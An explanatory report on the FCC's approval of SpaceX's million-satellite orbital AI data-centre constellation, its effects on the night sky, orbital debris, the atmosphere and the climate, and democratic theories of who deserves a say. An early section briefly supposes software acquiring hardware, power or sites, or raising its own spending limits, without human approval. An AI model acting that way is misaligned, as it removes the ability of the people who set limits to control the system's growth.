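# Who speaks for people affected by the expansion of AI infrastructure they had no part in designing

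## What is an AI expansion decision, and who is left out of it?

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio use of US commercial satellites, allowed the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites as data centres for artificial intelligence. The constellation, Starmind, would add to the 42,000 Starlink internet satellites that SpaceX plans, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. A single US agency made the decision, though the satellites could be visible from every country.

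AI systems run in data centres, large collections of computers that need electricity, cooling and space. A data centre on the ground can cover several football fields, and its demand for power and water has led communities to resist construction nearby, as Tokos (2026) describes in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*. An orbital data centre is a solar-powered satellite that carries computers for AI work. A constellation is a group of satellites that an operator runs as one system. SpaceX's competitors include Starcloud, which has a plan for 88,000 orbital data centres, and Blue Origin, which has one for 51,000, according to FCC chairman Brendan Carr (2026) in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*.

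### Three kinds of expansion decision

An expansion decision is a decision by people or software to build, enlarge or extend an infrastructure system. These decisions fall into three kinds, which differ in how much people leave to software.

In a human expansion decision, people choose to build more capacity for AI. SpaceX's Starmind satellite project involves several such decisions. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, the FCC granted the application ten months later, and SpaceX has yet to choose how many satellites to launch. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), the authorisation does not specify whether the company must launch all of them. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that the project is "not going to happen" at all. Permission is therefore one decision among several, and people who want a say need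 to know which decisions are still open.

In delegated operation, software makes operating choices within limits that people approved. This is common in computing. Cloud customers, for example, set a ceiling and let software rent more servers when demand rises and release them when it falls. Most such choices are too small to count as expansion, but together they can increase hardware and electricity use without anyone making a new decision. In orbit, the licence would set some of the limits. The FCC's order for Starmind allows six operating altitudes and inclinations (an orbit's tilt relative to the equator), and any software that steered the satellites would have to keep to them.

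In autonomous acquisition, software decides to obtain more sites, power or hardware, and no person approves the purchase or limits its size. People discuss this prospect, but there seems to be no public example of it. The applicant for Starmind was a company, Space Exploration Holdings, LLC, which can hold a licence and be held responsible for breaking its terms. Software is not a legal person, so it would have to act through one.

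Delegated operation becomes autonomous acquisition when the software can raise its own limits. A program that rents servers within a fixed budget is carrying out a human decision, even if nobody reviews the individual purchases. If the same program could increase the budget or sign for a new site, the people who set the original limit would no longer be deciding how far the system grows. In an intermediate case, software drafts the expansion plan and a board approves it without much scrutiny. Formally, the board has still made the decision, which matters for who is responsible when something goes wrong.

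### Outsiders, and what they might be owed

Outsiders are people who take no part in designing, approving or running a system but bear some of its effects. One effect of orbital data centres would be on the night sky. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, modelled three designs and found that the satellites would form large rings, each passing through the sky twice a day. They warn that without dimmer satellites or hard limits on their number, visible satellites could outnumber visible stars at certain times of night.

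The effects can also be good. ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports that proponents argue computing in space would ease pressure on power grids and reduce demand for large data centres on Earth. Someone who lives beside the site of a planned data centre is also an outsider to Starmind, and might welcome it.

Some outsiders can influence the decision much more easily than others. The satellite company Viasat and Amazon's Kuiper Systems asked the FCC to refuse the application; both firms know the regulator well and can pay lawyers. The American Astronomical Society also objected, and its US members can at least vote for the politicians who oversee the FCC. Astronomers at the European Southern Observatory, an organisation of European states with telescopes in Chile, have no such vote. They issued a statement against the approval, and BBC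 Sky at Night Magazine's *Impact astronomy, pollute the atmosphere, risk major collisions* (2026) covered the statement on 4 December, nine days after the FCC had decided. Most people who would see the satellites belong to no organisation that follows FCC proceedings. Some of the people who would live under the finished constellation have not been born, since the licence's last deployment deadline is in November 2040.

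Saying that outsiders deserve "a say" leaves open what they are owed. It could be at least four things: information, a hearing, a vote or veto, or compensation.

Information means learning about a company's plans early enough and in enough detail to judge them. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) provided some of this information. It listed the number of satellites, their altitudes and frequencies, the rules SpaceX wanted the agency to waive, and where to find the documents.

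A hearing is a chance to put one's case to a body before it decides. It can be held in writing, as when the same notice gave interested parties 30 days to file comments or petitions. Its value depends on what the body may take into account. In July 2026 the FCC approved Eärendil-1, a test satellite with an 18-metre mirror for beaming sunlight to the ground, after more than 1,800 public comments had raised concerns about the night sky and the orbital environment. As Randolph (2026) recounts in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*, the agency considered itself unable to act on these concerns and answered, in effect, that they were not its problem.

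A vote gives a person a share in a decision, though they can be outvoted, while a veto lets one party stop the project alone. If every affected state had a veto over every large satellite constellation, those vetoes would probably block nearly all constellations, including some that most of the world wanted. A vote avoids that problem but requires deciding who can vote, which is not obvious for a satellite that passes over most of the planet.

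Compensation is payment for a loss, and it can be made without the recipient's consent. Governments that take land for a railway commonly pay the owner, who has no power to refuse. Payment works best where the loss has a price. *Space Sustainability* (2026), a book chapter from the Swiss university EPFL, cites an estimate that satellite constellations could add $34.8 million to the lifetime cost of one astronomical survey, LSST, because its telescope would have to observe for longer to recover what it lost. An operator could in principle pay that amount. It is harder to say what sum would make up for a changed night sky, or who should receive it.

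Having one of the four does not guarantee the others. The FCC's notice offered information and a hearing, but no vote or compensation. Someone who complains that nobody asked the world about Starmind may mean any of the four, and resolving one complaint can leave the others unresolved.

### Orbit, spectrum and the global commons

Orbital data centres depend on two shared resources, orbit and spectrum. Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where most active satellites fly. SpaceX applied to use altitudes from 500 km to 2,000 km, which span an enormous volume of space.

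Satellites circle the Earth at several kilometres a second on paths that cross, so each needs a good deal of empty space around it. In 2009 the working satellite Iridium-33 hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos-2251, at an altitude of 790 km, and the debris spread from 200 km to 1,700 km, through almost the whole of low Earth orbit. Above a certain density of objects in orbit, one collision could set off others in a cascade, a possibility known as the Kessler syndrome. Space agencies do not use a single number for that threshold, and *Space Sustainability* reports that simulations of the risk vary considerably. There were about 14,500 active satellites in July 2026, and Starmind at full size would have nearly seventy times that number.

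Some orbits are also better than others for data centres, and several companies want the same ones. These orbits follow the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening, local time, which keeps a data centre in constant sunlight.

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies. Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area at the same time can drown each other out, so users must divide frequencies among themselves or take turns. Unlike an orbit full of debris, a frequency can be used again as soon as a transmitter stops. SpaceX asked for two bands on what the FCC calls a non-interference, unprotected basis, which means that Starmind must not interfere with other users of those bands and has no protection from interference by them. Most of Starmind's traffic would travel between satellites by laser, so the radio links that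 brought a million satellites before a radio regulator are a secondary part of the design.

No state owns radio frequencies or orbits. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out national claims to outer space, and in any case a satellite in low orbit passes over many countries in an hour and a half. States coordinate their use of frequencies and the associated orbits through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Article 44 of its constitution, which ITU (2023) quotes in a resolution, describes both as "limited natural resources" that members must use rationally, efficiently and economically, so that all countries may have equitable access. SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law around solar power satellites, records that the ITU already considered spectrum and the geostationary orbit "not subject to appropriation" in the 1970s. The geostationary orbit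 is much higher, and satellites in it keep pace with the Earth's rotation.

Areas or resources like this, outside any state's territory and open to many users, are called global commons. The high seas and the deep seabed are other examples. Two tests from economics help explain what can go wrong with them. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for the rest. A private good, such as a sandwich, is both. A club good, such as a subscription satellite service, is excludable but hardly rivalrous until its capacity runs out. A public good, such as the view of the stars, is neither. Low Earth orbit is rivalrous but hard to close off, which makes it a common resource. It is prone to overuse because an operator who pays to limit debris bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every competitor.

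Rules can change which category a resource belongs to. A regulator that can punish unlicensed transmission makes spectrum excludable within its own borders, and *Space Sustainability* points out that suitable rules could do the same for orbital slots. The two tests also do not cover everyone's interests. Rivalry describes the problem between satellite operators, who use up room that other operators want. A person on the ground who misses the dark sky is not competing for an orbit, so even rules that divided orbits perfectly among companies could do nothing for that person.

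People also draw opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody owns orbit. Some conclude that everyone is free to use it, so a company able to build there needs only its own government's permission. *Space Sustainability* argues that because no single user can keep orbit safe, all countries, along with scientists, civil society and Indigenous groups, should have meaningful roles in setting limits. Orbit's status as a commons does not by itself settle which conclusion is right.

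### Who decides what

Several bodies each hold part of the authority over a project like Starmind. In the United States, according to Tokos, the FCC handles spectrum and licensing, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees launches, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration represents the government's own satellite systems. In letters to members of Congress in July 2026, the FCC derived its licensing power from four matters: harmful interference, efficient use of spectrum, foreign ownership and orbital debris (Carr, 2026). Internationally, the ITU allocates bands to types of radio service and registers the frequencies that states assign, according to IISL's *Spectrum Management / ITU-R*.

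| Body | What it decides | What it does not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether to apply, what to build, how much of a licence to use | Whether it may transmit or launch |
| FCC | Whether a US commercial system may use radio frequencies, and on what terms, including debris | By its own reading, effects on the environment or astronomy |
| FAA | Whether a commercial launch or re-entry may go ahead | Which frequencies a satellite uses |
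| US courts | Whether an agency kept to the law, if someone entitled to sue brings a case | Whether the project is a good idea |
| ITU | Which services may use which bands; what goes on the international register | How many satellites a state may license, or how bright they are |
| UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space | What its member states can agree to recommend or to propose as a treaty | Whether any particular project gets a licence |

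Some effects are not clearly the responsibility of any of these bodies. None of them licenses the brightness of a satellite. Atmospheric pollution is less clear, because metals from burnt-up satellites might count as an effect of the system that the FCC licensed. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) suggests that challengers could compare these metals to factory emissions that travel downwind, which the Supreme Court has treated as part of a project's own effects. But the law firm adds that the FAA licenses launches and re-entries separately, which could make it harder to attribute the damage to the FCC's decision.

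The gap is wider abroad. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Private companies could ruin the night sky for the entire world* that the FCC can approve projects that change the sky around the world and that international space law has no tools to stop it from doing so. But the FCC has authority over foreign operators only where they use ground stations in the United States or serve customers there. Of the nine companies on the Secure World Foundation's list of orbital data centre projects, four are not American. A stricter FCC could hold back Starmind but would still have no authority over a constellation that another state licensed for customers elsewhere.

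## What would people outside the decision bear, and what might they gain?

Most of what is known about Starmind's effects on outsiders comes from astronomers and debris specialists. They work from the partial designs that companies file with the FCC, so their numbers depend heavily on assumptions about unbuilt satellites. Claims about its benefits come mainly from SpaceX.

### The night sky

Boley and colleagues took three designs as described: Starmind, Blue Origin's Sunrise, and Cowboy Space's smaller Stampede. All three use rings along the day–night line. Stampede has one ring, Sunrise has two that cross in an X, and Starmind combines an X with a dense shell of satellites on orbits tilted about 30° to the equator.

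A May 2026 update to SpaceX's filing gives a total of one million satellites, but the orbits it lists hold 1,198,120. Boley and colleagues modelled the larger number, so their counts for Starmind are probably about a fifth too high for a constellation of one million.

SpaceX told the FCC to expect an area of about 800 square metres per satellite, including solar panels and radiators, and the study used that figure for all three designs. The figure may be too small, because SpaceX has since mentioned 1,500 square metres, and Cowboy Space 3,870.

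To estimate brightness, the study treats each satellite as a matt sphere that reflects a fifth of the sunlight reaching it. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a lower number means a brighter object and a difference of five means a factor of 100. In this model a satellite's magnitude is

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2ζ/3π²)((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)] + 5 log₁₀ R + kχ

Here ζ is the area times the reflectivity (160 square metres), φ is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, R is the distance in metres, and kχ is the dimming by the air. For a satellite 550 km overhead and lit from the side, the formula gives a magnitude of about −0.5, brighter than all but two stars in the night sky. That is a thousand times brighter than the limit the International Astronomical Union asks operators to observe at that height, which is magnitude 7, just too faint for the naked eye.

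The model treats each satellite as a sphere, which is a crude approximation of a machine made of flat panels. It matched the average brightness of Starlink satellites in 2020 and 2021, but it leaves out the flashes of sunlight that panels reflect and assumes that no satellite tumbles out of control. It also assumes no effort to dim the satellites, although such efforts could make them much fainter. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) modelled the body, solar array and radiators separately and found a roughly similar range of brightness.

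At a latitude of 30° in local winter, someone under a very dark sky can see about 470 stars brighter than magnitude 5 and more than 10° above the horizon. The last column below gives the number of satellites that would be that bright and that high at 6 p.m., or at 7 p.m. for Stampede. The ranges reflect whether each ring is kept tight or its orbits spread by up to 10° either way.

| Design | Satellites modelled | Altitude | Bright satellites in view |
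|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind | 1,198,120 | 550–1,002 km | 75,000–79,000 |
| Sunrise | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km | 5,700–6,000 |
| Stampede | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km | about 1,500 |

The rings are highest in the sky at around six in the morning and six in the evening. At low and middle latitudes in summer, those are daylight hours and few people would notice them. In winter the sky is dark or nearly dark at those times, and the rings would sweep across it over the next two hours. Starmind's tilted shell would add satellites over the tropics and subtropics, but at a latitude of 50° it would rise only about 10° above the horizon.

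The effect is strongest near the poles because every ring passes almost over both of them. In Madrid, a ring would rise and set as the Earth turned beneath it. Close to a pole, the Earth's rotation mostly turns an observer on the spot, so part of the ring stays above the horizon all day. In midwinter the Sun does not rise there, but satellites hundreds of kilometres up still catch its light. Residents of Inuvik, a Canadian town at 68° north, could see a ring 24 hours a day. Antarctic research stations would have a similar view in June.

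Other assumptions lead to much lower numbers. In *Large or bright satellite constellations*, a European Southern Observatory (ESO) study, Hainaut (2026) assumed that SpaceX would meet the magnitude 7 limit. Almost none of the million satellites would then be visible to the eye, and together they would add 0.5 to 1.5% to the natural brightness of the sky. If they were a magnitude or two brighter, nearly 2,000 would be visible an hour after sunset. Hainaut also spread the ring satellites around the whole globe and mostly considered a later hour, and both choices lower the count. Jangid and colleagues, who assumed brighter satellites, found that a moonless sky near twilight would brighten by more than 1,000%.

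Much therefore depends on whether SpaceX can make an enormous satellite look very faint. In its reply to objectors at the FCC, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the company calls magnitude 7 a goal, which is weaker than a commitment. Most satellites now in orbit are brighter than that. Building fewer but larger data centres might not help either. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) estimates that one proposed design, covering 15 square kilometres, would be visible in daylight.

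Telescopes would lose data even if the satellites were too faint to see with the naked eye. Hainaut found that trails could spoil up to 28% of the image area at ESO's Very Large Telescope in Chile at the worst times, and proposes limiting the total in orbit to about 100,000 satellites, all of them faint. For the Rubin Observatory, also in Chile, Jangid and colleagues estimate that streaks would appear in up to 80% of exposures on the worst nights and in about 20% over a year. Satellites would interfere with infrared telescopes all night because they give off heat even in the Earth's shadow.

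Orbiting mirrors would brighten the whole sky far more than dim data centres would. Reflect Orbital, the start-up behind the Eärendil-1 test mirror, hopes to have 50,000 mirrors in orbit by 2035 to sell sunlight at night. ESO's *Beyond the limit* (2026), which presents Hainaut's results, estimates that this many would make the sky up to three to four times as bright as it is now. Hainaut told Randolph that even the darkest places on Earth could end up with skies like those above a suburban town. The best observatory sites now have less than 1% of added light. ESO's brightness estimate is for mirrors whose beams point away from the observer. The effect is stronger near a beam, and *Atmospheric Light Pollution by Proposed Reflect Orbital Space Mirrors* (2026) calculates that one full-size mirror would alter the night up to about 30 km away. Hainaut had to guess the orbits because Reflect Orbital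 has not published them. The company has permission only for Eärendil-1.

### Collisions

A collision in orbit can harm people who have never heard of the satellites' owners. *Space Sustainability* describes how satellites warn of cyclones, map floods for rescue teams and track drought. Debris from a collision can disable any of these satellites.

*Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) calculates how many satellites a constellation can keep in orbit before its own debris starts to build up. It compares the rate at which collisions create fragments with the rate at which drag from the thin upper atmosphere removes them. The critical number rises in proportion to the density of the air, and falls as satellites get larger and as each break-up produces more fragments big enough to destroy another satellite. Lewis assumes 112 such fragments per break-up. The calculation also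 accounts for collision avoidance and for satellites on their way up or down.

Higher orbits have room for far fewer satellites because the air thins quickly with height. At 1,800 km, the top of Sunrise's range, the limit for runaway debris growth is less than one satellite, and Blue Origin plans at least 300 in each orbital plane. At 700 km the limit is 16,824 satellites of Starlink's size, and Stampede would have 20,000 at that height or above.

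Lewis distinguishes unstable constellations, whose debris grows to a higher level and then stops, from runaway ones, whose debris keeps growing. Nine of the 16 constellations in the study exceed the threshold for instability, runaway growth or both. Six may be runaway, including Starmind, Sunrise and Stampede. Size alone is a poor predictor of stability, since a planned constellation of 528 satellites fails the stability test and one of 15,000 passes.

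Most of Lewis's assumptions favour the companies because they are more optimistic than real conditions. The model assumes that the orbit is otherwise empty at the start, that avoidance manoeuvres always work and remove 99% of the collision risk, and that only 1% of satellites fail. The satellite designs are partly guesswork, but Starmind is still above the runaway threshold when the model uses SpaceX's own figures of 3,000 kg and 800 square metres. A greater weakness is that the model gives no dates. Debris that grows without limit over infinite time might take a few decades to become a serious problem, or far longer.

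SpaceX had already told the FCC that such fears were exaggerated. It calculated that Starmind would fill 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, and reported having one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. That record is good evidence that SpaceX can manage about 10,000 satellites. The volume figure is less reassuring because debris from the 2009 collision spread so far.

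Operators would also have to manage a million satellites with little interruption. Boley and colleagues cite the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a possible collision would arise if every operator lost control at once. The current estimate is less than three days, and they expect a constellation of this size could leave no usable time to react.

### The atmosphere and the ground

SpaceX expects each satellite to last about five years. Keeping a million in orbit would mean replacing 200,000 a year, with one coming down about every three minutes. At 3,000 kg each, they would bring 600,000 tonnes of hardware into the atmosphere every year. *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (2026) puts the present amount at about 1,600 tonnes.

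Launching the same mass in the first place would take 6,000 launches a year, or about 16 a day, at 100 tonnes each. Rockets that burn carbon-based fuel leave soot high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Boley and colleagues expect exhaust to grow roughly in line with the mass launched, but they do not estimate the soot or its effect on the climate. Both would depend on the engines, and this is one of the least certain effects.

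There is somewhat more evidence on metals. Satellites are made largely of aluminium, which turns into fine aluminium oxide particles as they burn up. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes a simulation by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA of 10,000 tonnes re-entering each year. In the simulation, the particles gathered between 10 and 30 km up, at latitudes above 30° in both hemispheres, and the springtime ozone hole became weaker. That change would be welcome, but Starmind's 600,000 tonnes would be 60 times the simulated amount, and scientists know too little about the chemistry to extrapolate that far. SpaceX acknowledges gaps in the science and says it will start with far fewer satellites and measure what happens.

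Some debris could also reach the ground. A common US standard allows each re-entering satellite up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. If 200,000 satellites a year barely met that standard, the expected number of people injured or killed would be 20 a year. The number could be close to zero if the satellites burn up completely or come down over empty ocean, and SpaceX has reason to design for that. But a risk acceptable for one satellite may not be acceptable for 200,000 a year, and Lewis observes that regulators typically assess debris risks one satellite at a time.

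### The claimed gains

SpaceX says Starmind would provide AI computing for billions of users while using less land, water and grid power than data centres on the ground.

The computing capacity could be very large. A million satellites running on 100 kilowatts each would use 100 gigawatts, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. But the satellites would not have constant sunlight. Boley and colleagues calculate that an orbit along the day–night line stays sunlit all year only above about 1,400 km, and Starmind's licence only allows orbits up to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Half of the modelled satellites are in the tilted shell, where many would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. They would need batteries or would have to pause heavy computing, which raises the cost of the project without ruling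 it out.

The claim about land, water and grids is true of the satellites, which use none of these once they are in orbit. The effect on a town depends on what companies would otherwise have built there. If an orbital data centre replaces one planned for the town, residents keep the water and power it would have used. If demand for AI grows as fast as SpaceX expects, companies may build both in orbit and on the ground, and Starmind would only slow the growth on the ground.

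SpaceX calls orbital data centres the most ecologically sustainable way to build computing infrastructure. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025), an independent study of carbon emissions, contradicts this. It found that running workloads in orbit causes significantly more emissions than running similar workloads on Earth. Longer missions did better because they spread the emissions from launch over more work. SpaceX argues that fully reusable rockets emit less carbon per tonne launched. That should narrow the gap but may not close it, because launch and re-entry were not the only sources of emissions.

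About two billion people worldwide have no internet access. In low-income countries 24% of people are online, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Satellite internet services can help, and in January 2025 the OneWeb network began to support voter enrolment in rural South Africa. An orbital data centre, however, does not provide internet access. Starmind would send its results down through Starlink, so people without a connection could not use them. The first to gain would probably be people who already buy AI services, and only if computing in orbit made those services cheaper or better.

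### Who bears each effect

The figures below are for Starmind at full size, except in the row on mirrors.

| Effect | Who bears it | How large | Reversible? | Do they also gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible satellites | Most people in winter, especially near the poles | From almost none to about 79,000 at once, depending on dimming | Yes, once the satellites come down | Some do, as users of AI |
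| Lost telescope images | Astronomers and the public that funds them | Streaks in about 20% of Rubin's exposures over a year | Not for events that happen only once | Little |
| Sky glow from 50,000 mirrors | Everyone outdoors at night, and wildlife | A sky up to three to four times as bright | Yes, once the mirrors come down | Only buyers of the sunlight and their customers |
| Growing debris | Other operators and everyone who relies on satellites | Above the runaway threshold, on an unknown timescale | Slowly in low orbits, hardly at all in high ones | Some do |
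| Metals and soot in the air | Everyone | Nearly 400 times today's re-entering mass, with unknown effects | Probably, over years, if launches stop | Some do |
| Falling debris | People beneath re-entry paths | From near zero to about 20 casualties a year | No | Only by chance |
| Carbon emissions | Everyone, including future generations | Significantly more than the same work on the ground | Not for centuries | Some do |
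| Less building on the ground | Communities near planned data centres, as a benefit | Unknown, and zero if companies build in both places | Yes, if companies return to the site | Yes |

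## Does being affected give people a right to a say?

Most of the people who would live under Starmind had no part in the decision to license it. Whether they should have had one depends partly on the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle comes from a maxim of Roman law, "what touches all", which Lane, in *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change*, traces to a law of 531 about guardians. If several guardians jointly looked after a child, all of them had to consent before the arrangement could end. This gave each guardian a veto, which is workable for three or four people who know each other. Modern supporters of the principle usually ask for a share in the decision instead.

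### How the principle grows to include everyone

The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the all-affected principle its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, recount that Dahl thought this was probably the best general rule anyone would find for deciding whom to include, but that he almost immediately listed its awkward results. City residents might get a vote on schools but not on zoning. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

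A democracy needs a rule for who gets a say because it cannot settle by a vote who gets to vote. It would first have to decide who could take part in that vote, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan, who named this the boundary problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes over boundaries. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, thinks Whelan gave up too early. He argues that although voting, as a method, cannot determine who the voters are, people use it because of an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, and they can use that ideal to decide who should be included.

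Arrhenius supports this with an invented case in which the US government plans a nuclear test and lets its citizens choose between two sites. Fallout from the first would land on Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from the second into Mexico. The citizens choose the second. Every citizen had an equal vote, yet the procedure was clearly unfair to Mexicans. A milder, real case is the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the choice of site through their parliament, and the Danes, who might have suffered most from a serious accident, had almost no say.

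In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle, taken strictly, covers many more people than the neighbours of a power plant. Lagerspetz's *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) sets out the steps of the argument, which also apply to Starmind.

If only people whom a decision actually affects may vote on it, nobody can list the voters without knowing the result. If the FCC approves the satellites, they affect people who watch the night sky. If it rejects them and companies build data centres on the ground instead, the decision affects the people who live nearby. The obvious solution is to give a vote to everyone whom either outcome might affect, which includes both groups.

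But someone also chose which proposal to consider. The FCC was asked about one company's plan for a million satellites, but it could have been asked about 100,000 dim ones, or about launching none until scientists understood the effects on the atmosphere. Any money or time spent on one thing could have gone to something else, so if people have a claim whenever some possible proposal might affect them, almost everyone has a claim on every decision. Goodin accepted this conclusion, writing that ideally almost every person alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

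Goodin also accepted that nobody could run the world that way, and looked for something close to it. One fallback was compensation under international law for outsiders whom a decision harms. His later paper, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, proposes another tier of government to deal only with matters that cross borders. Everyone affected across borders would have one vote for its representatives, and towns and states would keep control of their own affairs. He argues that voting with one's neighbours made sense when neighbours were the people whose actions mattered most, but that they no longer reliably are.

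Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle so that they could draw boundaries, but under Goodin's version there would ideally be none. Any practical boundary then needs some other justification. Goodin's version also does not imply that a larger group is better than a smaller one. If all of humanity cannot vote on Starmind, that alone is no reason to prefer a vote of all Americans to a vote of the people who live under the brightest part of the rings.

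Including too many people can also do harm. Goodin thought it wouldn't, because voters with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters act on prejudice, trivial interests and dislike of how others live. A million of them could easily outvote a thousand people whose lives the decision would change.

Some critics reject the principle. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines five reasons for it, including self-government, welfare and fairness, and finds that all fail. Others would protect outsiders by limiting what a decision may do to them. *Defining the demos* compares this to the ordinary rule that people may run their own lives as long as they do not injure others. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a vote is weak protection for a minority that will always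 lose. For example, a firm limit on debris would do more for a small Arctic town than a few thousand votes among billions.

That seems right for serious harms on which there is broad agreement. It is less helpful for the night sky, because people disagree about how much change is too much. Somebody has to choose the limit, which again raises the question of who should take part. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. When a decision hurts people who cannot influence it, that is a reason to investigate, and the remedy may be a right to speak or a duty on officials to consider the people affected. This version is much easier to defend than Goodin's, but it gives outsiders much less.

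### Only those whom the decision binds

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (Andrić 2020) defines one version, on which people should have a say in a decision if and only if they are subject to it. Campaigns for the vote have often relied on this idea. During the French Revolution, Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature.

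Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that the principle would expand the electorate well beyond its present size, although at first it seems to change it little. He starts from the premise that a state must justify its use of coercion to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part. He argues that a closed border coerces foreigners as well as citizens, since guards may stop them by force, so foreigners are entitled to help decide how the border works. David Miller replied that border controls are not coercive because they prevent a person from doing one thing and leave other options open, whereas coercion forces a person into a particular course of action. Abizadeh defended his view in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010).

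It is also hard to say who counts as bound by a law. Arrhenius notes that Sweden's seat belt law binds him even if he never travels by car, because he would be liable if he rode without one. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on Earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. Some laws apply even to people who never leave home, as states have long claimed the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency abroad. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle has to be supplemented by the all-affected principle anyway, and works best as one part of it.

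Starmind shows why the all-subjected principle needs a supplement. The FCC's licence governs what SpaceX may do, but it imposes no duties on a resident of Inuvik, the Canadian town that could see a ring of satellites all day in midwinter. She could lose her dark sky without being subject to the decision in any ordinary sense, so she has no claim under the principle. Neither do the Mexicans in Arrhenius's example. People who find the nuclear test unfair therefore need another explanation, either its effects on Mexicans or a limit on what Americans may do to them.

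### Votes in proportion to stake

Giving everyone affected a say doesn't require giving them all an equal say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They point out that much of political life already works roughly this way. Towns decide local matters, and individuals decide where to live and what to believe. Equal votes in a national election also fit the rule, as long as citizens have roughly equal stakes in the result.

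They also prove a small theorem about it. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

w = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes for their own interests, x wins when those who do better under x have more total weight than those who do better under y. This happens exactly when the sum of f(I) over everyone is larger under x. The weighted vote therefore always picks the option with the greater total benefit, as f measures it. It also cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as ordinary majority votes sometimes do.

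A hypothetical project would give 1,000 people $1 million each and cost 8 billion other people $1 each. For simplicity, each dollar at stake counts as one vote. In a second vote, each person in the larger group loses 10 cents instead of $1.

| Loss per person | One person, one vote | Votes weighted by dollars at stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,000 for, 8 billion against: rejected | 1 billion for, 8 billion against: rejected |
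| 10 cents | 1,000 for, 8 billion against: rejected | 1 billion for, 800 million against: approved |

The project wins the weighted vote if the loss per person falls below 12.5 cents. It loses the equal vote however small the loss, even at a hundredth of a cent. That is a serious defect, because nearly any useful project causes a tiny loss for a great many people. At 10 cents, the gains exceed the losses by $200 million. The winners could each give up $800,000 to repay everyone else and still be $200,000 better off. But the weighted vote doesn't require this, and sending 10 cents to 8 billion people would probably cost more than the money sent.

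The result also depends heavily on how one measures a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure it by human flourishing, and an extra dollar usually adds less to the flourishing of someone who already has many. Suppose everyone starts with $10,000 and flourishing is the natural logarithm of a person's wealth. A gain of $1 million then has a weight of about 4.6, or 4,600 for all 1,000 winners. A loss of 10 cents has a weight of 0.00001, but 8 billion such losses add up to 80,000. With the same people, money and voting rule as before, the project now loses by about 17 to 1.

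Such small losses can add up to a large one, but many versions of the all-affected principle count only significant effects. Mark Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits it to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. If a loss of $1 is too small to give someone a vote, the 1,000 winners decide alone, and they approve a project that costs the world $8 billion for a gain of $1 billion. Small losses also accumulate across projects. A person who would not notice one such project would notice 500 of them, and the same is true of satellite constellations.

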